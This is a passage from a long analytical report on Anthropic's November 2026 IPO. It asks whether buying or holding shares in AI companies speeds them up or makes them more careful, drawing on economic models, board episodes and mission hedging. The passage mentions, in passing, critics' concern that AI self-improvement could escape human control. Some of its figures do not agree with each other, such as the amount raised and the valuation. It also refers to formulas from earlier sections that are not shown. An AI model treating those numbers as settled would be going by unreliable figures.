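Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. It had planned to sell 801.4 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*, but strong demand let it sell 956.4 million at the higher price. Its seven co-founders also sold some of their own shares. Together these sales raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO on record.

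Anthropic raised more money through two further sales, both at $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the underwriters, the banks that managed the offering, had fully used their option to buy extra new shares. Seven technology companies also bought shares in a private placement, which is a sale to chosen buyers instead of the public.

| Sale | Shares | Amount | Who received the money |
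|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the original offering | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Extra new shares under the underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares in the original offering | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | The seven co-founders |
| Private placement | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion | |

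Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees, or 98% of the total. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold about 3.37 million shares a day after the debut. These sales are almost certainly part of the co-founders' sale in the table, not additional to it, since 3.37 million is a seventh of 23.6 million.

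At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares promised through options and similar awards. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. The rise did not increase the $83 Anthropic received for each new share.

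### What Anthropic can do with the money

Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists the company's stated uses for the money, which are broad enough to cover almost any spending: operating expenses, computing and infrastructure, hiring and keeping employees, and general corporate purposes. Some of the money will pay taxes on employees' stock awards, and some may go to acquisitions, though Anthropic had no material agreements to make any.

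Anthropic already had a lot of money when it listed. At the end of September 2026 it held about $132 billion, and in the first nine months of the year it had an operating loss of only $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. The listing added about $117 billion after fees, bringing the total to roughly $249 billion, enough to pay for more than six years of computing at the rate Anthropic spent in the third quarter.

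The money matters more for Anthropic's purchase commitments. The cash it held in September covered about 29% of the roughly $450 billion it must pay under its contracts before the end of 2030. With the money from the listing, it can cover about 55%. Anthropic can now survive a much larger fall in revenue, or order more chips and accept the same risk as before. Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing power than it has ordered.

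The cash may also help Anthropic's suppliers borrow, since lenders should be more willing to finance a data center if its main tenant has $249 billion. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips, and that they might deliver capacity late or not at all if that financing became unavailable, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*.

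Suppose the listing leads Anthropic to spend 10% more on compute at every date than it otherwise would have. The extra compute would cost around $45 billion by the end of 2030, if Anthropic's contracts are a fair guide. By the earlier formula, Anthropic would reach a given scale of training about 22 days sooner if compute kept growing fivefold a year, or about 50 days sooner if it only doubled each year. Nobody outside the company knows whether 10% is close to the real figure. If Anthropic would have raised the money privately and ordered the same chips anyway, the listing would not help it reach that scale any sooner.

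### Institutions that bought in the offering

A fund that bought $10 million of shares in the offering supplied about 0.0085% of the money Anthropic received. Its proportional contribution to a 22-day speed-up would be about 2.7 minutes, without accounting for other investors who would have bought the same shares if the fund had not.

Institutions ordered more than $500 billion of shares in Anthropic's listing, and individuals ordered $115–120 billion, according to Bloomberg figures reported in Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower*. Over half of the nearly 1,200 firms that placed orders received no shares.

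These orders overstate what investors wanted because they are non-binding and padded, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*. A fund that wants $10 million of a popular share may ask for $60 million because it expects the banks to cut its order. But the $615 billion of orders would have covered the $93.5 billion public offering even if only about 15% of them had been genuine. If one ordinary fund had stayed away, the banks could easily have given its shares to another, so the replacement share for a *fixed* number of shares at a *fixed* price was probably above 0.99. At 0.99, the fund's 2.7 minutes shrink to less than two seconds.

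However, neither the number of shares nor their price was fixed. Under its original terms, the offering could have raised at most $64.4 billion before the underwriters' option. Anthropic and its founders raised $81.3 billion because so many investors wanted shares. If the whole increase was a response to demand, and each buyer caused a proportional part of it, then about 21 cents of every dollar was money that Anthropic and its founders would not otherwise have raised. The replacement share is then 0.79, and the fund's contribution becomes about half a minute.

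This is probably too high, since Anthropic could have raised the price and sold more shares with far fewer orders. But it shows a gap in the argument that no buyer matters when an offering is oversubscribed, because even a fund that ordered shares and received none added a little to the demand that pushed up the price.

### The technology companies

Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of shares in the private placement. AMD bought $2.5 billion; Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron bought $1 billion each; and TSMC bought $500 million. Any one of these companies would have been harder to replace than an ordinary fund, but Anthropic had so many other willing buyers that it could probably have sold them most of that company's shares.

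Some of this money had also been promised before the listing. Observer reports that Google's purchase reduced what it still owed Anthropic under an earlier agreement, and that AMD's counted toward an earlier commitment. The listing determined when they paid and at what price.

All seven sell chips, memory, networking equipment or cloud computing that Anthropic uses, directly or through its suppliers, so some of their investment may return to them as sales. Nvidia, for example, gains a larger customer if Anthropic grows. These seven paid the same $83 a share as everyone else, though a supplier with that motive might pay more than an investor who wants only a financial return, which would lower Anthropic's cost of capital.

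### People who bought afterwards

Individuals received roughly 15% of the public offering, or about $14 billion of shares. Like the funds, they bought mostly new shares that other people also wanted.

Anyone who bought shares on 19 November or later was paying another investor, but for a short time trading could still affect how much Anthropic raised. In a typical IPO, the underwriters sell about 15% more shares than the original offering. If the price stays above the offer price, they use their option to buy those extra shares from the company. If it falls below, they can buy them more cheaply on the market, which supports the price, and the company receives nothing for them. The option on Anthropic's shares was worth $12.2 billion to the company.

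The first day's buyers kept the price well above the $83 offer price, and the underwriters' use of the option was announced before trading opened on the second day. Later that day the shares fell by as much as 15%, to around the offer price, and on 24 November they dropped below it. If the shares had fallen well below $83 on the first day, Anthropic might have received several billion dollars less. No ordinary purchase on 19 November could have decided whether that happened, because the shares closed $14 above the offer price.

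A purchase since then affects Anthropic only through the share price. At the earlier figure of $1 in market value for each dollar of buying, $1,000 of purchases raises the company's value by about $1,000. If Anthropic sold new shares equal to 2% of its existing ones while the effect lasted, it would receive about $20 more for them, or two cents for each dollar the investor spent. That is over 200 times the revised estimate for Microsoft's AI work, mainly because Microsoft buys back more shares than it issues. A young company that still sells shares is more exposed to its share price than a mature one, even when both are listed. But Anthropic would receive the extra $20 only if it sold new shares soon, and with $249 billion in hand it has little reason to sell any.

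### Index funds

Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large non-financial companies listed on Nasdaq, on 21 December. Nasdaq's rules let a large newly listed company qualify after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index have to buy Anthropic's shares, whatever their managers think of them. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) puts these purchases at roughly $6 billion, while a JPMorgan analyst expected more than $12 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026).

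The funds will buy from existing shareholders, so Anthropic will receive none of this money. But professional investors knew in November that the purchases were coming, and a fund manager could order shares at $83 partly because index funds would have to buy some of them later, perhaps at a higher price. The research firm Intropic estimated before the debut that index funds of all kinds would want shares equal to about 28% of the offering. Index investors as a group may therefore have helped Anthropic get a higher price without choosing to.

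Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion, so their $6–12 billion of Anthropic purchases would be 0.75% to 1.5% of that money. Someone with $10,000 in one of these funds will soon own only $75 to $150 of Anthropic. Selling the investment to avoid this would also mean selling about $9,900 of other companies, though an alignment-motivated investor may object to several of those too.

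### The "MisAnthropic" statement

On the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety, a US research non-profit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic", which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to achieve recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better versions of themselves) despite warning that it could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

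At least 80 people signed. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, they include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) adds the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. The signatories therefore don't necessarily all think AI is advancing too quickly. Some may object mainly to the regulation that Anthropic supports, or to what they see as hypocrisy.

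The charge about racing has support in Anthropic's prospectus, which described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Mowshowitz read the document as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to complete that cycle. The charge about weaker commitments is also partly true, since in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Whether this makes Anthropic unsafe depends on the standard used, and the statement includes no test of Anthropic's models and no comparison with other developers.

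*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The company's prospectus contains a partial answer, since about 80 of the 261 pages in its main body describe risks, including catastrophic ones. Mowshowitz still thought the prospectus played down the danger, and he noted that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. So the company's answer to the charge of racing is largely that its competitors would race without it.

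In the passages these outlets quote, the statement's signatories ask people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but not to refuse its shares. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed it, came closer to asking for a boycott when he urged potential investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". If several small investors had stayed out because of him, others would have bought their shares. The criticism is more likely to affect Anthropic through recruits or legislators who trusted its reputation for safety.

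### Why OpenAI did not list

Sam Altman gave safety as his reason for keeping OpenAI private. On 12 September he said that it would not list in 2026 and that an IPO would come at an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). At the end of the month he explained that OpenAI first had to be able to make confident claims about its models' safety, and that he did not want additional pressure while it worked out how. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026) also quotes him as saying that it would be "kind of bad for the world" if the company waited too long.

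Altman's argument is about what shareholders expect, not how much money they provide. Some of Anthropic's investors do expect it to stay ahead of its competitors. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the IPO, said most of the value would go to "whoever is at the frontier". If many shareholders agree, Anthropic's share price will probably drop when the company falls behind or delays a model. But Baillie Gifford held this view while Anthropic was still private, so a company can't avoid this pressure just by staying private.

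OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. It lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026), and a prospectus would have led the public to compare its losses with Anthropic's. Altman may have been both sincere about safety and glad to avoid the comparison.

Despite the delay, OpenAI kept raising money privately, seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By early November it had secured $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). In December it was still trying to complete a round. Sarah Kunst, a venture capitalist, told Marketplace that the stock market has far more money than all the rich people who want to invest privately.

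OpenAI's weaker finances explain some of the difference between the two companies, so the comparison is imperfect evidence. But it suggests that private investors could not easily have supplied all the money Anthropic raised by listing, even though other investors could have replaced any one buyer. Anthropic's decision to list may therefore have mattered much more than any one investor's decision to buy shares.

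### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October, a month before the listing, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. At the IPO valuation, 5% of the company is worth $55 billion to $75 billion, depending on whether one counts the promised shares.

The board may choose to give the fund another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, which the company has not disclosed. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the board could first add shares when Anthropic's value reached $2.25 trillion, and the extra 2% would be worth $45 billion.

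The fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* explains that Anthropic chose this structure so that the fund could pay particular groups of people as well as donate to non-profits. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions. It had not said who would govern the fund, who could receive money, or when payments would start. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

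Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will serve public purposes, counting the fund, its co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth, and its program for matching employees' donations. Part of any future profit would therefore go to the public, which an investor might count in the company's favor. But the fund gives Anthropic no reason to slow down, because when the company grows faster, the fund's shares are worth more and the board can add to them. The example Anthropic emphasized was help for workers whose jobs AI affects, and it said that its own safety research would stay within the business, so the fund is not mainly a plan to pay for AI safety.

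## Whether investors can make a company more careful

An investor who adds almost nothing to a company's budget might still change how the company uses it. She can vote her shares, talk privately to its leaders, or win a seat on the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Using ownership or access in these ways to change what a company does is called voice. If she replaced an investor who cared only about profit, the company also has one fewer owner pressing it to hurry.

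A company has most reason to listen to investors it can't replace, but their money also adds most to its budget. Once the company has the money, an investor keeps her influence only if she has votes, a contract or the founders' trust.

### Tallinn's attempt

In The Cognitive Revolution's 2023 interview *Pausing the AI Revolution*, Jaan Tallinn said that he had invested in AI research companies to gain influence, not to make money. He didn't want to accelerate them, so he avoided large stakes and put in "just enough to have a voice".

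He also said he told founders that he was investing his own money, so he had no clients to answer to and could give up profits if that did some good. For example, he wouldn't push them to take a defense contract they felt uneasy about. This protects founders who want to be careful from an impatient investor, but it gives him no way to restrain founders who want to go faster.

Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board but turned down a seat at Anthropic. Semafor reported that he argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Muehlhauser, who shared Tallinn's worries, joined Anthropic's board and stayed until 2024. It is hard to tell what difference this made, because the board met in private and the founders had similar worries.

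When Tallinn said in 2023 that "Plan A failed", he was reacting to the labs' refusal to sign the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded. He complained of "a dissonance between privately being concerned and then publicly trying to avoid any steps". He still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab, but he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used for training.

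Anthropic has a rule against signing petitions, so this is weak evidence that his investment gave him no influence. But even as the company's first lead investor, he couldn't get it to endorse a temporary slowdown.

By April 2026, Tallinn was claiming even less influence. He told the podcast Manifold that as Anthropic's board had grown, each stakeholder had "less and less voice", and that events moved too fast for anyone who wasn't in town to follow. When the host asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time, Tallinn said he hadn't, at least not directly. He said he had refused a board seat because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at places like the Future of Life Institute. He also said he doesn't think he can make an AI company do something it doesn't want to do.

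He was more hopeful about the companies themselves. He called the Mythos delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies would not self-regulate, and he hoped it would relieve the pressure on rivals. But he had shifted his own strategy toward creating public demand for regulation.

Tallinn also suggested that employees have influence. He said that leaders who acknowledge the danger of AI seem more legitimate to their staff, and he took the billions Mark Zuckerberg spent on hiring as some evidence that dismissing the danger is expensive. If he is right, a few dozen sought-after researchers may influence a company more than a billionaire shareholder does.

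### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy was more explicit about paying for influence. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit with no shares to sell. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* explains that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with another director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the extra research its money would fund.

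Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was still nearly a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of roughly $32 million. If nobody else would have provided that money, the formula from earlier in the report implies that OpenAI reached a given scale about 12 weeks sooner, assuming fivefold growth a year. The effect on the whole field was probably much smaller, because Google had far more resources and OpenAI wasn't clearly ahead.

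OpenAI may not have needed Open Philanthropy's grant in 2017. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that Sam Altman's attitude had been closer to a friendly invitation than to an offer of a board seat in exchange for urgently needed money. But Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and the grant's later payments were probably harder to replace.

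Critics immediately noticed the price. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) considered whether Open Philanthropy only wanted to spend $30 million on AI and had found no other organization that could use that much money. He replied that this contradicted the reasons given for the grant, which depended on the partnership.

Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. While he was there, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It also set up its for-profit company, took $1 billion from Microsoft and trained GPT-3. Having Karnofsky on the board therefore didn't stop OpenAI from becoming a commercial company, though he may not have wanted to stop it.

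A commenter in the same forum discussion defended the grant, saying that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter admitted that it is hard to establish what any one director changes, but denied that the grant had created OpenAI, which was indeed more than a year old by then. Karnofsky later said that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world.

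Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion but had no seat on its board. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

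OpenAI's directors used the strongest formal power anyone can have over a chief executive, the power to dismiss him, and they couldn't make the dismissal last. They gave no detailed public explanation at the time, which made it harder for staff to support them. But OpenAI couldn't operate without its employees or Microsoft's computers, and neither the employees nor Microsoft depended on the board.

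### What Anthropic's shareholders can decide

Investors can't buy full control of Anthropic's board, because a Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors. Anthropic announced this arrangement in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust was to choose one of five directors at first and a majority within four years. Paul Christiano, whose argument for selling a few shares in harmful companies appears above, was one of the first trustees.

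Ordinary shareholders elect the other directors. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, also gives shareholders a vote on most mergers and on changes to the company's charter. Anthropic made its new Public Benefit Fund conditional on their approval as well. The board and the managers decide when to train or release a model.

Shareholders also have a limited right to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. At a listed company, shareholders who together own at least $2 million of shares (about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price) can ask a Delaware court to enforce this duty. But the law gives directors a lot of discretion, so a lawsuit claiming that Anthropic was developing AI too fast would probably fail.

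A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also weaken the Trust by changing its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe in case the arrangement worked badly. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, complained that Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority had to be, and argued that the Trust might be powerless. Giving shareholders more votes would therefore not necessarily make Anthropic more careful, because if most of them wanted faster growth, they might vote to weaken the Trust.

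A large stake doesn't guarantee a vote either. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights and no board seat, according to court documents. The shares sold in the November listing, including the private placement, come to about 11% of the company at the offer price. Even if each of those shares had one vote and all the buyers agreed, they couldn't win a shareholder vote alone.

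### Why a small shareholder might vote for caution

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, use a model of polluting companies to study when responsible shareholders should stay and vote instead of selling. (Oliver Hart signed the 2026 statement against Anthropic.) Each company causes harm worth h and could prevent it at a cost of d, so preventing it is worthwhile for society if h is greater than d. Shareholders care mostly about their own wealth but give some weight, λ, to everyone else's welfare. A λ of 0 means complete selfishness, and a λ of 1 means valuing a stranger's dollar as much as one's own.

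Suppose the company holds a binding vote on whether to prevent the harm. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company loses s × d if the vote passes. Other people avoid harm worth h, but the other shareholders pay the rest of the cost. She votes for prevention if

λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d.

When s is tiny, her own loss is close to zero, so she votes for prevention whenever h is greater than d, even if she cares only slightly about other people. If most shareholders are like her, the vote produces the best outcome for society.

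Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic waste product for $19 million instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. The pollution caused about $350 million in damage. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning the waste would have cost them $3.8 million. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost about 19 cents. The family would have needed a λ of at least 1% to vote for burning the waste, while almost any λ above zero would have been enough for the small investor.

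Selling is less effective than voting in the model because selfish investors buy many of the shares, while the seller alone bears the cost of a less balanced portfolio. Nobody sells if even the most caring investors value the avoided harm at less than three quarters of the cost of preventing it. With DuPont's figures, at least some investors would need a λ of about 4% for anyone to sell. Selling works better than voting if most shareholders are completely selfish, because a vote would then fail. Neither strategy usually gives the best outcome.

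The result for voting depends on several assumptions that fit AI companies badly:

- The vote is binding. Most shareholder resolutions in the United States are advisory, so a board can ignore even one that wins.
- Every shareholder owns a tiny part of the company. Suppose a year of safety testing would cost Larkspur $100 million and spare the public $1 billion of expected harm. Ana, with her 100 shares, would lose $800. A founder who owned half the company would lose $50 million, and would need a λ of more than 5% to vote for the testing.
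- Everyone knows how much harm the company does. Investors in AI disagree about whether the risk is close to zero or includes human extinction, and even a very generous shareholder will vote against delay if she thinks there is nothing to prevent.
- Rivals don't undo the benefit. A clean company in the model sells as much as a dirty one, but an AI company that waits a year may lose its customers to a less careful competitor.

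Shareholders who own every competitor could partly solve the last problem. Broccardo and colleagues find that their result still holds if shareholders vote on all the companies they own at once. Someone with an index fund loses little when customers leave Alphabet for Amazon, so she has more reason than either company's managers to support a slowdown by both. But antitrust law might forbid the companies to agree to slow down, and she has no vote at OpenAI as long as it stays private.

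*Exit versus Voice* has two other findings that are more encouraging for people who refuse to take part. A boycott by workers is more likely to succeed when their skills are scarce, which supports Tallinn's point about researchers. Public refusals are better than votes at changing opinions, because the media can report each famous person who joins, whereas a shareholder vote makes news at most twice.

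### Paying a company to be careful

An investor can also offer better terms to a company that agrees to change. *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) studies when this works, assuming ordinary investors will fund any profitable project, however harmful.

Suppose an AI company called Larkspur can build its next model quickly for $20 million or carefully for $24 million, and expects to earn $26 million from it either way. Ordinary investors would fund either version, but the quick one leaves the founders $4 million more. If the founders care only about money, they will choose the careful version only if somebody makes up the $4 million. A responsible fund could do this by overpaying for shares that let it decide which version Larkspur builds.

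The fund must therefore accept a financial loss and compare what Larkspur does with what it would have done without the investment. A fund that only wants a clean portfolio will buy shares in companies that were going to be careful anyway, so its money doesn't change how they behave. Oehmke and Opp propose ranking investments by the harm they prevent for each dollar responsible investors put in, so a dangerous company that would change its behavior can be a better investment than a safe one.

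This is a problem for people who invested in Anthropic because its founders cared about safety. If the founders would have been just as careful with other investors, these people's money didn't make the company more careful. Tallinn's investment passes the test only if ordinary venture capitalists would have made Anthropic hurry, which is roughly what he believed.

The model also assumes that the investor and the company can write the careful choice into a contract. A term like "train this AI model safely" is harder to check than "burn this waste." Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million with no financial return, and received a board seat from which Karnofsky could argue for caution, but no control over which models OpenAI trained.

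Another assumption is that a careful company does more good than harm, so helping it expand is an improvement. Someone who thinks nobody can yet build more powerful AI safely would reject this, because in their view funding a careful company would just fund another dangerous model.

In a 2019 draft of *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp wrote that responsible investors need enough money to deter the harmful choice. Responsible investors in AI don't have that much. According to The Next Web, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, half of it for global health. The full $2 billion would have paid for less than six weeks of Anthropic's computing in the first half of the year.

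### Refusing to invest until a company reforms

An investor who can't afford to subsidize a company can still promise to buy its shares if it improves. In *Socially Responsible Divestment*, Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2024) compare this strategy with refusing to hold the shares whatever the company does. Refusing keeps the company smaller but gives its managers no reason to reform. The conditional promise gives them a reason, because reform raises the share price, but the higher price also helps the company expand.

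Whether exclusion or conditional investment leads to less harm depends on how much the reform achieves. Suppose exclusion shrinks an AI company by 2%, while investment lets it grow by 10%. If reform cuts the harm from each unit of the company's work by 30%, total harm falls to 1.10 × 0.70, or 77% of its original level, compared with 98% under exclusion. If the cut is only 5%, total harm rises to almost 105%. Conditional investment is better only if reform cuts harm per unit by more than about 11%.

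For AI, this depends on what makes a company dangerous. Letting outside experts test models for dangerous abilities might reduce the risk from each model by more than 11%. But if the main danger is that another strong competitor makes every company hurry, helping that competitor grow could do more harm than the testing prevents. Edmans and colleagues suggest that investors exclude businesses whose harm is hard to reduce, such as makers of controversial weapons. People who think frontier AI can't yet be made safe would put it in the same group.

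The promise must also be believable. Once a company has reformed, an investor who cares only about harm has no reason to buy its shares, because buying would help it grow. The company's managers can predict this, so they don't reform. An investor who also wants profit will buy, so she can have more influence than one who cares only about harm. This is an argument for alignment-motivated investors who openly want to make money, though Edmans and colleagues find that too strong an interest in profit sometimes makes reform less likely too.

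Investors' influence also depends on how much the company discloses. In the 2024 paper, poor information makes conditional investment harder because the investor has to offer a larger reward. Another version of *Socially Responsible Divestment* says in its abstract that greater disclosure can backfire, because the share price then more fully reflects what the reform cost. Economists haven't settled this even for pollution, which is far easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

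### What large institutions have asked for

Shareholder activism has occasionally worked at very large listed companies. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 put three climate-friendly directors on ExxonMobil's board by persuading much bigger funds to vote with it. Edmans and colleagues note that the firm spent $30 million on the campaign while holding a stake worth only $40 million.

The same campaign would fail at Meta or Alphabet, because their founders own shares with ten votes each. Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control about 51% at Alphabet. In 2024 an investor proposal for a report on misinformation created with generative AI won about 17% of the vote at Meta and 18% at Alphabet. If the founders voted against it, at least 43% of the other votes at Meta and 36% at Alphabet were in favor.

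Microsoft and Amazon have no such shares, but shareholder resolutions on AI have failed there too. In December 2024, about 36% of the votes cast at Microsoft supported a report on how the company obtains data to train AI. Earlier that year, a proposal for an AI committee on Amazon's board won about a tenth of the vote. The large fund managers that cast many of these votes usually side with management on such questions.

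Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, is one of the most active large shareholders. In 2023 it published its expectations on AI. It wants boards to understand the technology, manage its risks and be open about how they use it. In late 2025 it said it would support a resolution asking Microsoft to report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems, and would vote against letting Satya Nadella remain both chairman and chief executive.

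The fund also excludes some companies on ethical grounds. *Are exclusions by large public investors effective in changing the behavior* suggests that these exclusions may influence companies partly by signalling to their customers. But excluding a large technology company would be much harder for the fund than excluding a small weapons maker. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet over their business with Israel.

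Many funds that advertise high environmental and social standards also hold large amounts of stock in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, whose emissions are low compared with their revenue. These funds' ratings generally don't measure the risk that a future AI system escapes human control.

None of these resolutions, exclusions or published expectations asked a company to develop AI more slowly. Such a resolution might not reach a vote, because US rules let companies leave out proposals about their "ordinary business", which could well include the timing of a new model. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules, said that for the coming season it would stop reviewing most company decisions to leave proposals out.

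## Investing in AI to pay for safety work

An investor who can't make an AI company more careful can still donate what she earns from it. This is Jaan Tallinn's policy. In his 2025 exchange with Remmelt Ellen, he defended it partly by arguing that he gives more when he is richer and that his donations matter more if AI advances quickly.

These two points belong to separate arguments, one of which is about how much AI shares will earn. A donor who thinks the stock market underestimates AI may expect AI shares to do better than other investments, and she could spend the extra money on anything, including malaria nets. This argument fails if she is wrong about the market, or if AI transforms the economy but the gains go to customers or to a company whose shares she couldn't buy.

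The other argument is mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse, so that she has more money then. If AI advances faster than expected, safety work becomes more urgent, and AI shares have probably risen. If AI stalls, the shares do badly, but she needs the money less. She doesn't have to know more than other investors for this to work, and she may accept a somewhat lower average return.

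### A foundation that owns tobacco shares

*Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) presented the first formal model of how much a charitable foundation should invest in a company it opposes. In the model, a foundation that wants to reduce something harmful, such as smoking, invests its endowment. An unexpected event then changes both the amount of smoking and the value of the foundation's shares. Finally, the foundation spends everything it has on reducing smoking.

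Hedging helps if a dollar does more good when there is more smoking. This could happen because the damage grows faster than the activity, as when a species loses the last of its habitat, or because the foundation's method works in proportion to the size of the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

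Suppose there will be either 12 million smokers or 8 million, with equal probability, and each $1 million of advertising persuades 0.1% of them to quit. A foundation with $100 million in both cases persuades 1.2 million people or 800,000, an average of 1 million. If it holds tobacco shares instead, it might have $120 million when smoking is common and $80 million when it is rare. It then persuades 1.44 million people or 640,000, an average of 1.04 million. That is 4% more people for the same average amount of money, so the foundation could have about 4% less money with tobacco shares and still persuade as many people on average as it would without them.

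In Roth Tran's model, moving a little money from share k to share j changes the foundation's expected success by

E[U′] × E[rⱼ − rₖ] + (βⱼ − βₖ) × Cov(U′, rₘ − r₀) + Cov(U′, εⱼ − εₖ)

for each dollar of endowment. E means an average and Cov a covariance, which is positive when two things tend to be high together. U′ is the good that one more dollar would do, and r is a share's return. The market's return is rₘ, the return on a safe investment is r₀, and β measures how strongly a share moves with the market. The rest of a share's ups and downs are ε.

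The E[rⱼ − rₖ] term is the difference in average returns, and the β term covers market-wide risk. The ε term is the reason for mission hedging. Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of ε, but an anti-smoking foundation wants some exposure to the tobacco industry's ε because it tends to be high when smoking rises.

Roth Tran then added three reasons to avoid such investments: donors may give less to a foundation that holds objectionable investments, its managers may dislike owning them, and the investment may itself increase the harm. She found limited evidence that foundations increase the harm by buying existing shares. In one model she cites, ethical investors would have to account for at least a fifth of all investment in a polluting company before it cleaned up. Her finding about existing shares offers little reassurance to someone buying *new* shares in an AI start-up.

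### Dickens's calculation for AI

Michael Dickens, who has written several essays on how donors should invest, applied mission hedging to AI in 2022. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, he asked whether a donor should put her next dollar into AI shares as a hedge or into a diversified portfolio, borrowing to increase the portfolio's expected return.

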